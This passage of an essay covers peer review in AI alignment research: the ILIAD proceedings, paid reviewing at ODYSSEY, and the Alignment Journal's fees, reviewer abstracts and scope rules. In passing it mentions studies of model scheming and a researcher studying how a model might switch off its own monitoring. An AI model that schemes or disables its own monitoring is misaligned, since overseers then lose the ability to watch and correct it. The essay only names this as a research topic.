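A few researchers have tried to build something between a forum and a conference. About 120 people came to Berkeley for ILIAD in the summer of 2024, mostly to discuss the mathematical and conceptual side of alignment, and the organisers decided to publish peer-reviewed proceedings. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, academics call alignment research sloppy, ignorant of earlier work and full of hubris, while alignment researchers call academics slow, timid, obsessed with credentials and unable to abandon failed approaches. The organisers found substantial truth in many of these complaints.

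The organisers' own first attempt was also slow. They had each author review two other papers, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers had little experience of reviewing and had other priorities, and they took more than eight months to release nine papers. That was over twice the delay Hobbhahn complained about, even though they badly wanted to be quick. They called the delay "silly" and set a two-month limit for the next issue. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and were satisfied with the quality of the papers.

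For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of what the paper does, where it is weak and who should read it. The total came to about $850 a paper. According to the Alignment Journal, which several of the organisers went on to found, the first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over the abstracts, but there was little conflict. Because the conference also had deadlines, nobody can tell how much of the promptness was due to the money.

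### The Alignment Journal

The journal's founders planned to pay far more, roughly $500 to $2,000 a review. One possible scheme starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. A reviewer who wrote an excellent report on a 20-page paper in two weeks, and then the abstract, would get

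$$2 \times (100 + 20 \times 20) + 2 \times 100 + 300 = 1{,}500$$

dollars. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, which they compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

The journal's founders also listed ways that paying reviewers could go wrong. Reviewers may argue about the bonuses, editors may favour their friends, and other academics may see the payments as another way for alignment researchers to pocket donors' money. Many government employees can't accept payment for reviewing, including most staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, where some of the field's best-informed sceptics work. The journal would let them direct the fee to a charity, which the founders concede is a much weaker incentive.

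The reviewer abstract may matter more than the money. Readers learn from a conference only that a paper was accepted, and the NeurIPS experiments show how little that means. In an abstract, a critical reader can tell a donor that the theorem is correct but the assumptions are far from any real system, which is what Open Philanthropy spent much effort trying to learn about MIRI. Authors don't have to endorse the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept the final wording. Reviewers might soften a harsh abstract to avoid a withdrawal.

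MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit. At that time, the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Two papers had none, even though the journal was offering pay and inviting people to nominate themselves. The journal had only just opened, so we can't infer much from this about how it will do. But the shortage illustrates how few people in the field can judge such work, and money alone may not produce more of them quickly.

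To recruit more reviewers, the Alignment Journal's editors use language models to look for people in neighbouring fields whom nobody in the alignment community knows. The eight senior editors include Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist in London, and Benjamin Van Roy, who teaches at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind, as well as people from the field's own institutes, such as Vanessa Kosoy. The journal's funders are closer to the alignment community. It names the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as its first-year funder, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also backs alignment research groups.

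The journal's policy of seeking more negative results addresses the problem that MIRI left behind. These results include refutations of published work and attempts to formalise an idea that "failed for an articulable reason". A researcher who spends three years on a theory that doesn't work could therefore publish an explanation of why. This would reduce the penalty on risk in Gross and Bergstrom's model, but only if hiring committees valued the publication, and it is too early to know whether they will.

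The rules exclude a lot of current alignment research. Besides benchmarks and purely descriptive interpretability papers, the editors intend to reject without review

- tests of what models can do or tend to do, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance;
- training techniques without a principled basis that authors judge mainly by performance;
- studies of attacks and defences that don't engage with theory;
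- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution;
- surveys without deep synthesis.

They are also unlikely, for now, to review work on governance, security engineering or how people interact with AI.

This policy leaves a gap just where Summerfield and colleagues found weak evidence. Many studies of scheming test what models tend to do. The journal especially welcomes "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", so a careful study with a clear theory could be accepted. One that reports striking behaviour without a theory would be returned without review, and its authors would probably post it on a forum or send it to a conference, where reviewing has not changed. The editors chose this policy because machine learning conferences already accept much of this work and they want the journal to serve research that has no good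 home.

At the other extreme, the journal requires a conceptual argument to be "precise enough to be wrong". That is reasonable, but an exploratory researcher may need years to meet the requirement. Until then, she can get feedback from forums, colleagues and AI reviewers. Once she has a paper, she must choose between the journal and a conference, because the journal won't take work that has already appeared in full elsewhere. If she is an untenured professor, she will probably choose a conference that her department knows.

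Authors must also post a public preprint before they submit. Ben, a company researcher who studies how a model might switch off its own monitoring, can't submit his work to the journal.
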